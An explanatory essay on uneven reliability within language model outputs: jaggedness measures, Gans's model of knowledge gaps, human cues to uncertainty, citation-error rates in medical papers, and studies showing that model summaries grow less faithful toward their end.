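# Uneven reliability in language model output and how readers detect it

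## What uneven reliability means and why an average hides it

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes prose, code or mathematics on request. Its longer outputs tend to be sound in most places and wrong in a few, and the prose usually reads the same in both. This pattern is called uneven reliability, and it matters to anyone who has to decide which parts of an output to use.

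A model might write a ten-section report on a town's water supply for the town council. Nine sections are right about things like the age of the pipes, the rainfall and the number of households. The tenth estimates the cost of replacing the lead pipes, but it treats a price per metre as a price per foot, making the total more than three times the true figure. It has the same headings, tables and calm tone as the other nine. Counted by section, the report is 90% correct, but a council voting on the pipes will rely almost entirely on the tenth section.

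The council needed to know the local reliability of the cost section, which is the chance that this one part is correct, rather than the average reliability of the whole output. The error distribution describes whether an output's errors are spread evenly, clustered, or few but severe. Fluency is how well formed and easy to read a text is, whether or not it is true. A cue is anything a reader can notice without checking the facts and use to guess whether a part is reliable, such as a hedge, a clumsy sentence or a missing reference. Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of the statements that a well-calibrated reader holds with 80% confidence are true. In a spot check, a reader checks a few parts to judge the rest.

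### Jagged between tasks, jagged within one

The common word for unevenness in AI is "jagged". On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe models that could solve complex mathematical problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later, Ethan Mollick replied that he and his co-authors had written of a "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 paper on AI and knowledge workers, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it (O'Toole, 2026, in *Phrase*). The frontier in that paper separated tasks that AI did easily from tasks that seemed about as hard but that it could not do.

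The contrast with people struck Karpathy. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, quotes his remark that in the human brain knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* makes the same distinction, noting that one skill often predicts similar skills in a person but often does not in a model. (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders have made a related comparison between human and AI mistakes.) The Yale Review essay gives the example of a school problem about picking kiwis, to which researchers at Apple added the irrelevant detail that five of the fruit were smaller than average. Such details made several models of the time perform much worse, though a person would see that the sum had not changed.

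Because people are uneven too, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure a model against a human baseline. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score, divide by the human standard deviation, and cap the result so that one extreme score cannot dominate. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks, so a model that is equally far above or below people on every task scores zero. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human experts in competition mathematics and 1.02 below the human average in visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the same baselines, for an index of 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the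 numbers only to illustrate the method.

All of this is unevenness between tasks. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists the varieties that researchers have identified, which are unevenness across tasks, model sizes, amounts of reasoning and levels of problem complexity. None of the four concerns the parts of one document. A model could have a jaggedness index of zero and still put every error in a long answer into the same paragraph. For a written document, the useful human baseline is where a human author tends to go wrong and what a reader can notice when that happens, rather than a test score.

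A user who has learned that a model is poor at some task can give that task to someone else. But when quality varies within a single output, the user has already given the model the task and receives the good and bad parts together.

Performance within tasks has also remained uneven after many of the famous blunders were fixed. Metz reported that by April 2026, many of the weaknesses that Karpathy and others had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone. Mollick (2026) tried Anthropic's newest model in November and, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, rated it close to human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He still found that AI falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. These weaknesses were no longer simple errors or hallucinations (statements that are false or unsupported by the model's source), which he thinks makes them harder to describe.

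### A hundred claims, ten of them false

Suppose a report makes 100 claims, split evenly into ten sections, and ten of the claims are false. Its average reliability is 90% whether each section contains one false claim or one section contains all ten.

Imagine two ten-section reports with ten errors each, spread one per section in the first report and all in one section in the second. A reader who picks a section at random and checks all of it will find exactly one error in the first report. In the second, the reader has a 90% chance of finding none and a 10% chance of finding all ten. The average number of errors found is one in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the two reports, even though they call for quite different treatment.

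Now suppose the reader checks five individual claims drawn at random from the whole report. The first is true with probability 90/100, the second with probability 89/99 if the first was true, and so on. The chance of missing every error is 90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96, or about 58%. This calculation doesn't depend on section boundaries, so the result is the same in both arrangements. The table adds two more ways of choosing what to check.

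| What the reader checks | Claims checked | Chance of finding no error, one false claim per section | Chance of finding no error, all ten in one section |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole section | 10 | 0% | 90% |
| Five claims at random | 5 | 58% | 58% |
| Ten claims at random | 10 | 33% | 33% |
| One random claim from each section | 10 | 35% | 0% |

Reading one section closely is the best of these checks if errors are spread evenly and the worst if they cluster, and the reader rarely knows which is true. Finding no errors in one section is a good reason to trust the other nine only if the reader already has reason to think the sections are alike. If the reader knew that the report contained ten false claims, finding none in one section should lower their trust in the rest, because all ten would be among the remaining 90 claims.

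Checking one claim from each section takes the same ten checks and works tolerably well whether the errors are clustered or spread evenly, so it is the better choice when the reader doesn't know how they are distributed. After finding a false claim, the reader can check its neighbours, which are all false in the clustered report and all true in the even one.

Small samples can easily miss errors in any case. A reader has to check 25 of the report's 100 claims at random to bring the chance of missing all ten errors below 5%. If the report has only one false claim, and it is a severe one like the price of the water pipes, 25 random checks will miss it three times in four. Random sampling estimates how many claims are false but doesn't account for the harm each one would do, so the claims a decision depends on need checking whatever the sample shows. The table also leaves out the extra time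 it takes to check ten claims from ten places instead of ten in a row, because the reader must pick up the context each time. Scattered checks may also miss a contradiction between two neighbouring claims, which a reader might notice only by reading both.

### Gans's model of knowledge with gaps

The example of the hundred claims takes the arrangement of errors as given. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers a mathematical account of where those errors might come from. The model concerns separate questions that users put to a system, so it mainly describes unevenness between tasks. Its geometry also applies to a single long answer if one treats each claim as a small question, though this extends the original argument.

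Picture every possible question as a point on a line, with similar questions close together. Each question x has a correct answer, which is a number. As x moves along the line the correct answer wanders in a random walk of the kind that mathematicians call Brownian motion: for two questions a distance d apart, the difference between the answers is random with variance d. Nearby questions therefore have similar answers, but never reliably so. The AI system has the right answer at some scattered positions, which Gans calls knowledge points. For a question between two neighbouring knowledge points, a and b, it interpolates, meaning that it draws a straight line between the two known answers and reads off the value at x. Under these assumptions no other guess does better on average. The expected squared error of the guess is

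σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

At distance d from the left end of a gap of length X, the error is d(X − d)/X, or d − d²/X. It is zero at both ends, where the system has the answer, and greatest in the middle, where it is X/4. Across the gap, d averages X/2 and d² averages X²/3, so the average error is X/2 − X/3, or X/6. Average error is therefore proportional to the gap's length, and local reliability depends on how far a question lies from the nearest point where the system has the answer.

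Gans illustrates the consequence with a bridge. The knowledge points are pylons, and the planks between them sag more over longer spans. If the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, an engineer who averages over spans gets 5 metres. A person walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate an average span of up to 6 metres would wrongly accept the bridge based on the engineer's figure.

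This is a case of the inspection paradox, in which someone who arrives at a random place is more likely to land in a long interval than in a short one because long intervals take up more room. The effect is larger with randomly scattered knowledge points than on the bridge. If there are λ points per unit of length on average, each placed independently (a Poisson process), the average gap is 1/λ. Because the points are independent, the distance from a randomly placed question to the nearest point on each side also averages 1/λ. The gap that contains the question averages 2/λ, twice the ordinary gap. Since error is a sixth of gap length, the user's expected error is 1/(3λ), compared with 1/(6λ) for an average taken over gaps.

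A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) can resemble the engineer's average if it has one question per subject, regardless of how much of the question space each subject covers. On Gans's account, such a benchmark makes a system look twice as good as its users find it. The general multiplier is 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. Perfectly regular spacing has a CV of 0 and a multiplier of 1. The bridge has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so its CV is 0.6 and its multiplier is 1.36. Random scatter has a CV of 1 and a multiplier of 2. If very long gaps are common enough to make the variance infinite, the user's expected error is also infinite, even though the average gap is finite.

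Gans treats the growth of AI systems as an increase in λ. If the density of pylons doubles, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. The average error halves, and the error doesn't rise on any question. But the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans, and the multiplier is still 1.36, because every gap has shrunk by the same proportion. The fall in the Gemini index that Morris and colleagues calculated is consistent with this result, because their index measures absolute spread. In Gans's model, absolute spread also shrinks, while spread relative to the mean stays constant.

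Relative unevenness falls only if new knowledge goes to the right places. On a ten-metre stretch of the original bridge, with one span of each length, adding a pylon in the middle of the 2-metre span lowers the walker's average from 6.8 metres to 6.6. Adding it in the middle of the 8-metre span instead lowers the walker's average to 3.6. The average over spans is 3.3 metres either way, so a developer who watches only that average has no reason to prefer the second repair, even though it reduces the walker's average by sixteen times as much.

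### What a user gains from seeing the weak spots

Reliance means acting on an output without redoing or checking it. Gans values reliance at 1 − σ²(x)/q, where σ²(x) is the error, q is the largest error at which the system is still worth using, and 1 is the value of a perfect answer. Not using the system is worth 0. A user who cannot see σ²(x) has to rely on the system everywhere or nowhere. With random scatter, that user should rely on it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). If q lies between 1/(6λ) and 1/(3λ), an organisation that trusts the gap-by-gap benchmark will adopt a system that leaves its staff worse off than not using it.

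A perfectly calibrated user sees the local error and relies on the system only where that error is below q. On the bridge with q = 1, relying on the system everywhere loses 0.13 per question on average, so a user without a map of the errors should not rely on it. The calibrated user can rely on it across the whole of each 2-metre span, where the worst error is 0.5, and within 1.17 metres of either end of each 8-metre span. That covers about 43% of all questions and gains 0.24 per question, counting declined questions as zero, with no change to the system. With randomly scattered points, such a map adds the most when blind use breaks even, where its benefit is about a third of the value of an error-free system. Checking and warning signals therefore help most with systems that are almost good enough to trust outright.

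Real users don't get a perfect signal of where a model is likely to err. A noisy signal helps them less, and an uninformative one doesn't help at all. Without a useful signal, people have to learn by trial where the model is reliable, guessing how well one good answer predicts the next (experimenters have measured how people make those guesses). Gans shows that this learning is slow when the range of possible questions is wide and irregular. It can also stall, because someone who avoids a type of question after early failures collects no further evidence about it and may keep avoiding it after a new version has fixed the problem.

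### What the model assumes

Gans does not support the model's main assumptions with data, and does not claim to. The model uses a random walk because it is the simplest rough curve with a tidy formula, and puts questions on a single line because that allows exact results. Real questions differ in many ways at once. In more dimensions, the gaps become regions, and a random question still lands more often in large regions than in small ones, but the exact multiplier for error may not hold. In the model, answers are numbers that can be slightly off, whereas a claim in a report is often either true or false. Gans also assumes that the system makes the best possible use of what it has.

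This result depends mainly on the assumption that questions arrive uniformly along the line. If people mostly ask about well-covered subjects, the paradox can reverse. Suppose that 80% of a user's questions fell on the 2-metre spans and 20% on the 8-metre ones. The user would experience an average of 3.2 metres, better than the engineer's 5. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, states more generally that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst. Whether that holds varies by workplace. The doubling is best read as the result for one tractable case, and the more durable lesson is that the average has to weight each kind of question by how often the reader asks it.

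Unevenness may also have causes other than gaps in coverage. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) attributes it to training, which can make only a limited amount of adjustment and may concentrate it on a few abilities. If this theory is right, more training towards the same narrow objective might not reduce the unevenness, but adding objectives aimed at neglected abilities could.

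*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) provides experimental evidence, though from very small neural networks and an artificial game. Each network was given a series of boards and had to predict the probabilities for the next board's category. The right probabilities depended on a total from the current board and on an on-off setting carried over from earlier boards. On ordinary sequences the networks were almost perfect. Their average error was below 0.0003 bits (a measure of the distance between predicted and correct probabilities), more than thirty times better than the pass mark. On some sequences built to test the carried-over setting, their probabilities were off by about 0.25, the full distance between the right answers for "on" and "off". The game has one systematic rule, so missing facts cannot explain the failures. In one set of tests, most of the boards the networks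 miscategorized were near the cutoffs between categories.

The best way to spot-check output depends on why its reliability is uneven. If the weak parts lie wherever coverage is thin, a reader who doesn't know where that is can do little better than sample across the whole output. But if they cluster in recognisable places, such as borderline cases or neglected subjects, the reader can check those first.

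## How people judge which parts of another person's work to trust

People who check a colleague's report usually look first where they expect that colleague to make mistakes. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) describe what such readers know about human error and argue that little of it applies to language models.

On their account, human mistakes come at the edges of a person's knowledge. They cluster, so one mistake in calculus makes others likely, and they become more frequent when the person is tired or distracted. Ignorance also tends to show, since someone who makes calculus mistakes will probably answer "I don't know" to some calculus questions. Institutions have built checks for these kinds of mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers, who make mistakes if they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery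 and count the instruments afterwards.

Schneier and Sanders thought the models of early 2025 broke all these patterns. Errors came at seemingly random times and on any subject, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to write that cabbages eat goats. It sounded as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Someone who wanted help with a business problem would need to know that the model could reliably handle basic concepts such as money, as well as harder ones such as what makes a product profitable.

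Schneier and Sanders concede that some of this strangeness resembles human behaviour. Small changes in the wording of a request can change a model's response, just as pollsters find that small changes in a question can change people's answers. Models favour familiar names over rare ones, much as people choose whatever comes to mind first. Some models recalled the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, although training on more examples of such recall seemed to help. Some of the tricks that get models to break their rules, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people, but others, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of typed symbols, would not.

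These concessions weaken the claim that model errors fall at random. If a model tends to miss the middle of a document or to replace a rare name with a common one, a reader knows where to check. Tsiokos's small networks also erred in a pattern, often near the cutoffs between categories. Schneier and Sanders give no counts of errors for people or models, so their account of human error needs checking too.

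### Pauses, fillers and "I don't know"

Psychologists have measured how speakers show doubt. *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty* (Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues, 2003) describes the method Smith and Clark used in *On the Course of Answering Questions* (1993). Subjects first answered 40 factual questions aloud. For each question, they then rated their "feeling of knowing", or how sure they were that they would recognise the right answer if they saw it. Finally, they took a multiple-choice test on the same questions.

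When people had a lower feeling of knowing, they took longer to answer and more often used a rising tone, "uh" or "um", or a face-saving comment. But when they said they didn't know, a lower feeling of knowing went with a faster response, probably because someone who has no trace of the answer can stop searching at once, while someone who almost has it keeps looking.

Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, repeated the experiment and then played the recorded responses to listeners, who judged how likely the speaker was to know the answer. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came after a long delay or with a rising tone, but higher ratings to "I don't know" when it came after a long delay. Natural recordings mix many cues, so Brennan and Williams also edited the recordings so that the delay lasted either one or five seconds. The shorter delay raised the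 ratings of answers and lowered those of non-answers, which shows that the delay itself influenced the listeners. Filling the pause with "um" or "uh" lowered the ratings of answers more than a silent pause did.

*How Children and Adults Produce and Perceive Uncertainty in Audiovisual Speech* (Krahmer and Swerts, 2005) gives the most detailed figures, from a study that filmed 20 Dutch adults answering 40 questions each. The table shows the average feeling of knowing, on a 0 to 1 scale, for responses with and without each cue.

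| Cue | Answers with the cue | Answers without it | "I don't know" with the cue | "I don't know" without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| "Uh" or "um" | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| High final pitch | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Eyebrow movement | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Smile | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Marked facial expression | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

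Chance could explain the difference for smiles in answers. There were few non-answers to compare, so chance could also explain every difference in the last two columns except those for delays and fillers.

The cues are related to a speaker's feeling of knowing, but they leave much of it unexplained. Within one speaker's answers, the number of cues had an average correlation of −0.41 with the feeling of knowing, or about 17% of the variation when squared. Fillers are common even when a task is easy. In an experiment reported in Barr's *Trouble in Mind*, 18 speakers used a filler 55% of the time when describing a shape for the first time, and 39% of the time when describing a shape they had described before.

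The Dutch results also test whether people admit ignorance when they don't know an answer. The average speaker got about 29 of the 40 questions right, gave a wrong answer to six or seven and declined to answer about five. Together, the speakers failed to answer 225 questions correctly. They admitted ignorance on 96 of these (43%) and gave a wrong answer to the other 129. Their feeling of knowing averaged 0.94 for right answers and 0.70 for wrong ones, so they were less sure when they were wrong but still fairly confident. Krahmer and Swerts had offered a prize for the most correct answers, which rewarded guessing. People who expect to face consequences for mistakes would probably say "I don't know" more often.

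Adults who watched clips of these speakers rated their certainty at 0.79 on average for answers the speakers had felt sure about and 0.32 for answers they had not. The gap is wide, but Krahmer and Swerts chose clips only from the top and bottom of each speaker's ratings. The viewers also judged certainty rather than truth, so a speaker who was sure but wrong would have misled them.

Hesitation can also help a listener learn what the speaker knows. Barr had people learn made-up colour categories from recordings of a speaker they believed to be a trained expert. Learners needed an average of 1.4 rounds of study when the speaker hesitated over the borderline colours, compared with 1.9 when the hesitations didn't match the structure of the categories. These were preliminary results from only 12 learners, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

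### What a confident mistake costs

Swerts and colleagues, drawing on Smith and Clark, give two reasons why speakers show their doubts. Speakers don't want to imply certainty they lack, and they want to look less foolish if their answer turns out to be wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested that second motive in two experiments with college students. A mistake hurt a witness's overall credibility more if the witness had been confident about it.

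In the second experiment, which the British Psychological Society has summarised, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible than the unsure one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, participants found the unsure one more credible. The researchers warned that if people do not show appropriate degrees of confidence, one error will cast doubt on the other things they say.

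A made-up example shows why this reversal makes sense. Suppose a listener thinks a confident witness is 80% likely to be careful, in which case 95% of the witness's confident statements are true, and 20% likely to sound confident about everything, in which case only 60% are. The listener should expect the next confident statement to be true with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 88%. If it is false, the probability that the witness is careful falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.08), or one third, and trust in the next confident statement falls to about 72%. If the witness had said "I'm not sure, but I think" before making the same mistake, the listener would have little reason to trust their firm statements less, because a careful witness would have hedged in the same way.

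In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney asked participants to choose between two opposing witnesses. Participants favoured the witness whose confidence had matched what that witness knew, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices. When people have no evidence of how well someone's confidence matches their knowledge, they tend to assume that confidence indicates accuracy.

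Confidence is often a poor guide to accuracy, even when experts are speaking about their own work. The lawyers in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) were overconfident when they predicted whether they would achieve their goals in their cases. Lawyers with more years of experience were no better calibrated, and asking some of them to think of reasons they might fail did not help.

Other people can also inflate a speaker's confidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe a hesitant eyewitness who picks someone from a line-up and then hears from an officer that the choice was clearly right. By the trial, the witness is sincerely confident, and the jury cannot see the original doubt.

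A person's confidence partly indicates which parts of their work are right. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a 1984 experiment by Stephenson that used a general knowledge test. The correlation between confidence and accuracy within each person's answers averaged 0.48 but varied widely between people. They doubted that such results would hold for eyewitnesses, who see events that are richer and more stressful than a test and may feel that they should know what happened because they were there.

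### Which cues survive editing

Most of these cues disappear when people write. Clark and Fox Tree (2002) separate a speaker's message from "collateral signals" such as "I mean", which concern the act of speaking. Editing removes these signals, so the finished text doesn't show that a writer may have been stuck on one sentence for an hour and written the next in a minute.

A few spoken cues have written forms. *Beliefs About a Speaker Affect Feeling of Another's Knowing* (Mol, Kuhlen and colleagues, 2013) lists hedges such as "I think" and "most likely" among the signs of doubt, along with talking to oneself while searching for an answer. Speakers in the study by Swerts and colleagues also used more words when they were less sure (the correlation between length and feeling of knowing was −0.34). Hedges and long sentences are less informative in writing than in speech, because an author may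 add a hedge to satisfy a referee, and a copy-editor may shorten a rambling sentence without knowing that its author was unsure.

When authors don't know something, they mostly leave it out rather than write "I don't know." They can do this because they usually choose their subject, whereas the speakers in these experiments had to respond to every question. Leaving things out makes the text more reliable, even though the reader can't see what the author avoided. With a model, the user usually sets the questions. In the water report example, the council wanted a section on the cost of replacing the pipes, and the model wrote one. A human author who knew nothing about construction costs might have left the section out or asked an engineer to write it.

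The author's name and profession remain visible after editing, and they influence people's judgments. Mol and colleagues filmed a tax adviser answering questions on gardening and Dutch literature. They told some viewers that he was a gardener, others that he was a Dutch teacher, and the rest nothing about his job. For the gardening questions, viewers who thought he was a gardener rated his answers about 0.4 points higher on a six-point scale than those who thought he was a teacher. Whether he had felt sure or unsure of an answer made a difference of 2 points. For the literature questions, his supposed profession had no detectable effect. His manner therefore influenced viewers more than his supposed profession did, but readers of a printed text can't see an author's manner.

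### Wrong quotations in medical papers

Medical papers show how reliable human writing is after authors, referees and editors have worked on it. A reader can open each source a paper cites and check whether it supports the claim. Researchers in this field call a mismatch a quotation error, even when the author paraphrased the source. In an early example of a serious error, authors claimed that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that didn't mention the condition. In a minor error, authors reported 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

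*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of references were wrong in some way and 11.9% were seriously wrong. In *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, Mogull (2017) argued that such figures were too high because earlier studies had often divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references. Papers often cite the same reference several times, so there are more quotations than references. Mogull estimated that 14.5% of quotations were wrong.

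The latest estimate comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which pooled 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations and found that 16.9% were wrong, including 8.0% that were seriously wrong. An earlier estimate was 25.4%, but applying the new counting method to the 2015 studies gave 17.0%, so the fall reflects a change in counting rather than more careful authors. Error rates had not improved in 40 years. Baethge and Jergas say their estimate may be one of the last largely unaffected by AI, which makes it a useful human baseline.

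At these rates, a paper with 50 quotations would contain four serious errors on average. If each quotation independently had an 8% chance of being seriously wrong, only 1.5% of such papers would have no serious errors (0.92^50). If a few careless authors made most of the errors, many papers would have none and some would have far more than four. Jergas and Baethge wrote in 2015 that nobody knew whether the errors fell at random or were associated with particular kinds of article, author or topic.

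The 2025 review gives some indirect evidence that errors cluster. Its results imply that a similar new study could find an error rate from 5% to 46%. This suggests that some groups of papers are much worse than others, although some checkers may also have been stricter. It is still unclear whether errors cluster within a single paper, as Schneier and Sanders would expect.

Baethge and Jergas also looked for signs that might warn a reader of errors. Articles in more prestigious journals had slightly fewer errors, but the correlation was only about −0.25. Of the 16 studies that compared error rates with the number of references, 14 found no association. The overall error rate was also similar in surgical and non-surgical fields. Baethge and Jergas advise readers not to rely on a journal's prestige and recommend that they make spot checks.

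Carelessness sometimes shows in print. When several papers repeat the same misprint in a reference, their authors probably copied it from one another, though a reader would have to compare several reference lists to notice. Jergas and Baethge cite a study that used such misprints in physics papers to estimate that authors copy 70% to 90% of their citations from other papers' reference lists without reading the original.

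In an earlier study cited by Baethge and Jergas, Baethge judged 21% of wrong quotations to be highly important to the paper's message and 74% to be of intermediate importance. A wrong quotation usually looks just like a correct one, because both are plain statements followed by a reference. In this respect, published human writing is much closer to a model's output than Schneier and Sanders's comparison suggests.

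### More uneven, or uneven in unfamiliar places

One could argue that models are no more uneven than people. Gans's picture of scattered knowledge with gaps fits people too. Few people would be surprised that a brilliant surgeon can't keep accounts, because they have known many specialists and know roughly what each profession involves. They also know from their own schooling which subjects are hard. Nobody has grown up among language models, so a model's gaps look random even if they are as regular as a surgeon's.

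Suppose a person and a model each write a report with 100 claims, 20 of them hard for the author and 80 easy. Each gets eight of the hard claims and two of the easy ones wrong, but the person hedges all 20 hard claims and the model hedges none. A reader with time to check 20 claims can check the ones the person hedged and find eight of the ten errors. Checking 20 of the model's claims at random would find two errors on average. A reader who had learned which claims were hard for the model could check those and find eight.

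Some evidence suggests that recognizing when a speaker is unsure takes practice. When seven- and eight-year-olds watched the adult speakers in Krahmer and Swerts's experiment, they rated the confident answers 0.66 on average and the unsure ones 0.47. This difference of 0.19 was much smaller than the 0.47 difference in adults' ratings. Adults have had many more years to learn what a pause or a raised eyebrow means, but the children's general development may also explain the result.

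A model's claim that cabbages eat goats is harder to explain this way. Anyone who can solve calculus problems also knows that cabbages don't eat, so no person would have the same gap in their knowledge. A defender of the argument can reply that questions people see as related may be far apart for a model. But then the pattern of the model's strengths and weaknesses might be too intricate for a reader to learn, and its errors would be random for practical purposes. Mollick thinks the weaknesses of newer models are harder to describe than the old blunders, which gives this worry some support.

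Researchers could test whether models are more uneven than people or just less familiar to readers by giving people and models the same task, such as writing summaries, and recording where each makes mistakes. If models with the same overall accuracy as people had larger differences between their best and worst parts, they would be more uneven. If the differences were similar, researchers could test whether readers can learn a model's pattern of errors. They could show one group many of the model's outputs with the errors marked, then check whether that group finds errors in new outputs better than untrained readers do. If trained readers did as well as they do with human authors, unfamiliarity would explain most of the difficulty. The model would have to stay the same throughout, because a new version might have different weaknesses.

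Repeating the same request to a model would show whether its reliability follows a stable pattern that readers could learn. Schneier and Sanders point out that a model can answer one question many times in slightly different wording, but few people would tolerate being asked that way. To compare models with people fairly, researchers would also need experts to judge the same case twice without recognising it, since a person's judgment can change from one day to the next.

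How readers should check a model's work depends on whether its errors vary between attempts or repeat. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting a certain point wrong each time, independently of its other attempts. A user who asks three times and takes the majority answer will be wrong at most 2.8% of the time. But if the model always gets the same 10% of points wrong, all three answers will agree and the user will still be wrong on one point in ten. Asking again doesn't help in that case, so the reader has to know where the model is weak or check its claims against another source.

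## Summaries and medical notes: where in the document the errors fall

A summary is one of the easier model outputs to check, because the reader can compare it with its source. Researchers use the same comparison to measure faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports the summary's statements. A faithful summary can still be wrong if it repeats a mistake in its source. Researchers can score each part of a summary separately to see which parts are least faithful.

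### Scoring a summary in five parts

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini to summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, and 8,000 tokens is roughly 6,000 English words.) Each model wrote short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of up to 30% of the document's length.

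Yang and colleagues had a language model split each sentence into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. An entailment model, which estimates how strongly one text supports another, then compared each fact with each part of the source. Each fact's score, from 0 to 1, was the highest support it got from any part. For example, the sentence "The town replaced 400 pipes in 2019, most of them lead" contains three facts: the town replaced 400 pipes, it did so in 2019, and most of the pipes were lead. If these facts score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the sentence scores 0.65, the average.

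Yang and colleagues then divided each summary into five parts of equal length and averaged the scores in each part. They subtracted the last part's average from the mean of the first four, so a positive result means the summary is less faithful at the end.

For Llama's long summaries of 8,000-token documents, the averages for the five parts were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. The last is 10.8 points below the mean of the first four, 0.7175. An appendix to the paper lists this same row under GPT-4o mini and gives Llama 0.74, 0.79, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.67, a drop of 9.0 points. One of the labels must be wrong, but the last part has the lowest score in both rows.

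The endings of Llama's summaries scored lower than the rest at every document length, whether the source was a Wikipedia article, a scientific or medical paper, or a government report. Mistral's long summaries were the exception, with the last part scoring as well as the rest or better at six of the eight lengths. Its short summaries got worse at the end at seven of the eight.

Yang and colleagues report that the decline is more severe in long summaries. The appendix supports this for Llama, whose average drop was 6.6 points in short summaries and 8.3 in long ones, but not for GPT-4o mini, whose average drop was 9.7 points in short summaries and 8.4 in long ones.

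The decline is also too small to show where most of the errors are. Suppose the scores in the 10.8-point example were the shares of facts that the source supports. About 28% of the facts in each of the first four parts would then lack support, and 39% in the last. The last part would hold about 26% of all the unsupported facts, compared with 20% if they were spread evenly, so a reader who checked only that part would miss about three-quarters of them.

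However, the scores are better for comparing parts than for counting errors. When Yang and colleagues used a different method, with GPT-4 as the judge, Llama's long summaries scored 79% to 87% faithful overall, well above most of the scores for the separate parts.

The entailment scoring could cause some of the decline. Because the entailment model checks against one piece of the source at a time, a statement that combines two distant passages can get a low score even if it is faithful. If models tend to end with sentences that draw on the whole document, their endings would score low without being wrong. Human faithfulness ratings might not settle the matter, since *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that they are not accurate locally either.

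All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and three of them are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also struggled to write at length. For 7,000-token documents, Llama's long summaries averaged 834 words, although the prompt asked for at least 1,400. Yang and colleagues discarded summaries that repeated whole sentences or paragraphs, so the results exclude this common fault of long outputs.

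### Why the end might be weaker

Not all summaries show this decline, at least in news. Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles in the same way to test whether people also become less faithful as they go on, which might happen because summaries usually put the main points first. Scores for the human summaries dipped around the middle and recovered by the end, while scores for Llama's summaries of articles from the same collection fell below 0.6 in the final stretch.

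Yang and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it chooses the next word. On this account, a model that has already written a lot attends more to its own words and less to the source. Llama's attention weights for the last sentence of a summary were nearly four times those for the first and middle sentences. Mistral's weights were similar for all three, which fits the finding that it did not decline in long summaries.

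This is only a correlation, and the clearest contrast is between two models that differ in many other ways. Any model also has more of its own text to attend to by the last sentence than at the first. To show that attention causes the errors, researchers would have to change where a model attends, keep everything else the same, and see whether its endings contain fewer errors.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested several explanations, though for text that a model writes from memory. When GPT-4o wrote biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were correct, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. If the first 100 words of a long biography were as accurate as a short one, about 89.5% of the facts in the other 400 would be correct.

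Early errors didn't seem to cause the decline in accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues made the opening sentence false, the accuracy of the later sentences barely changed, from 90.8% to 91.2%. The amount of preceding text also made little difference. A 200-word section on the person's career was about 92.5% accurate after 100 words on their early life and 92.3% accurate after about 400.

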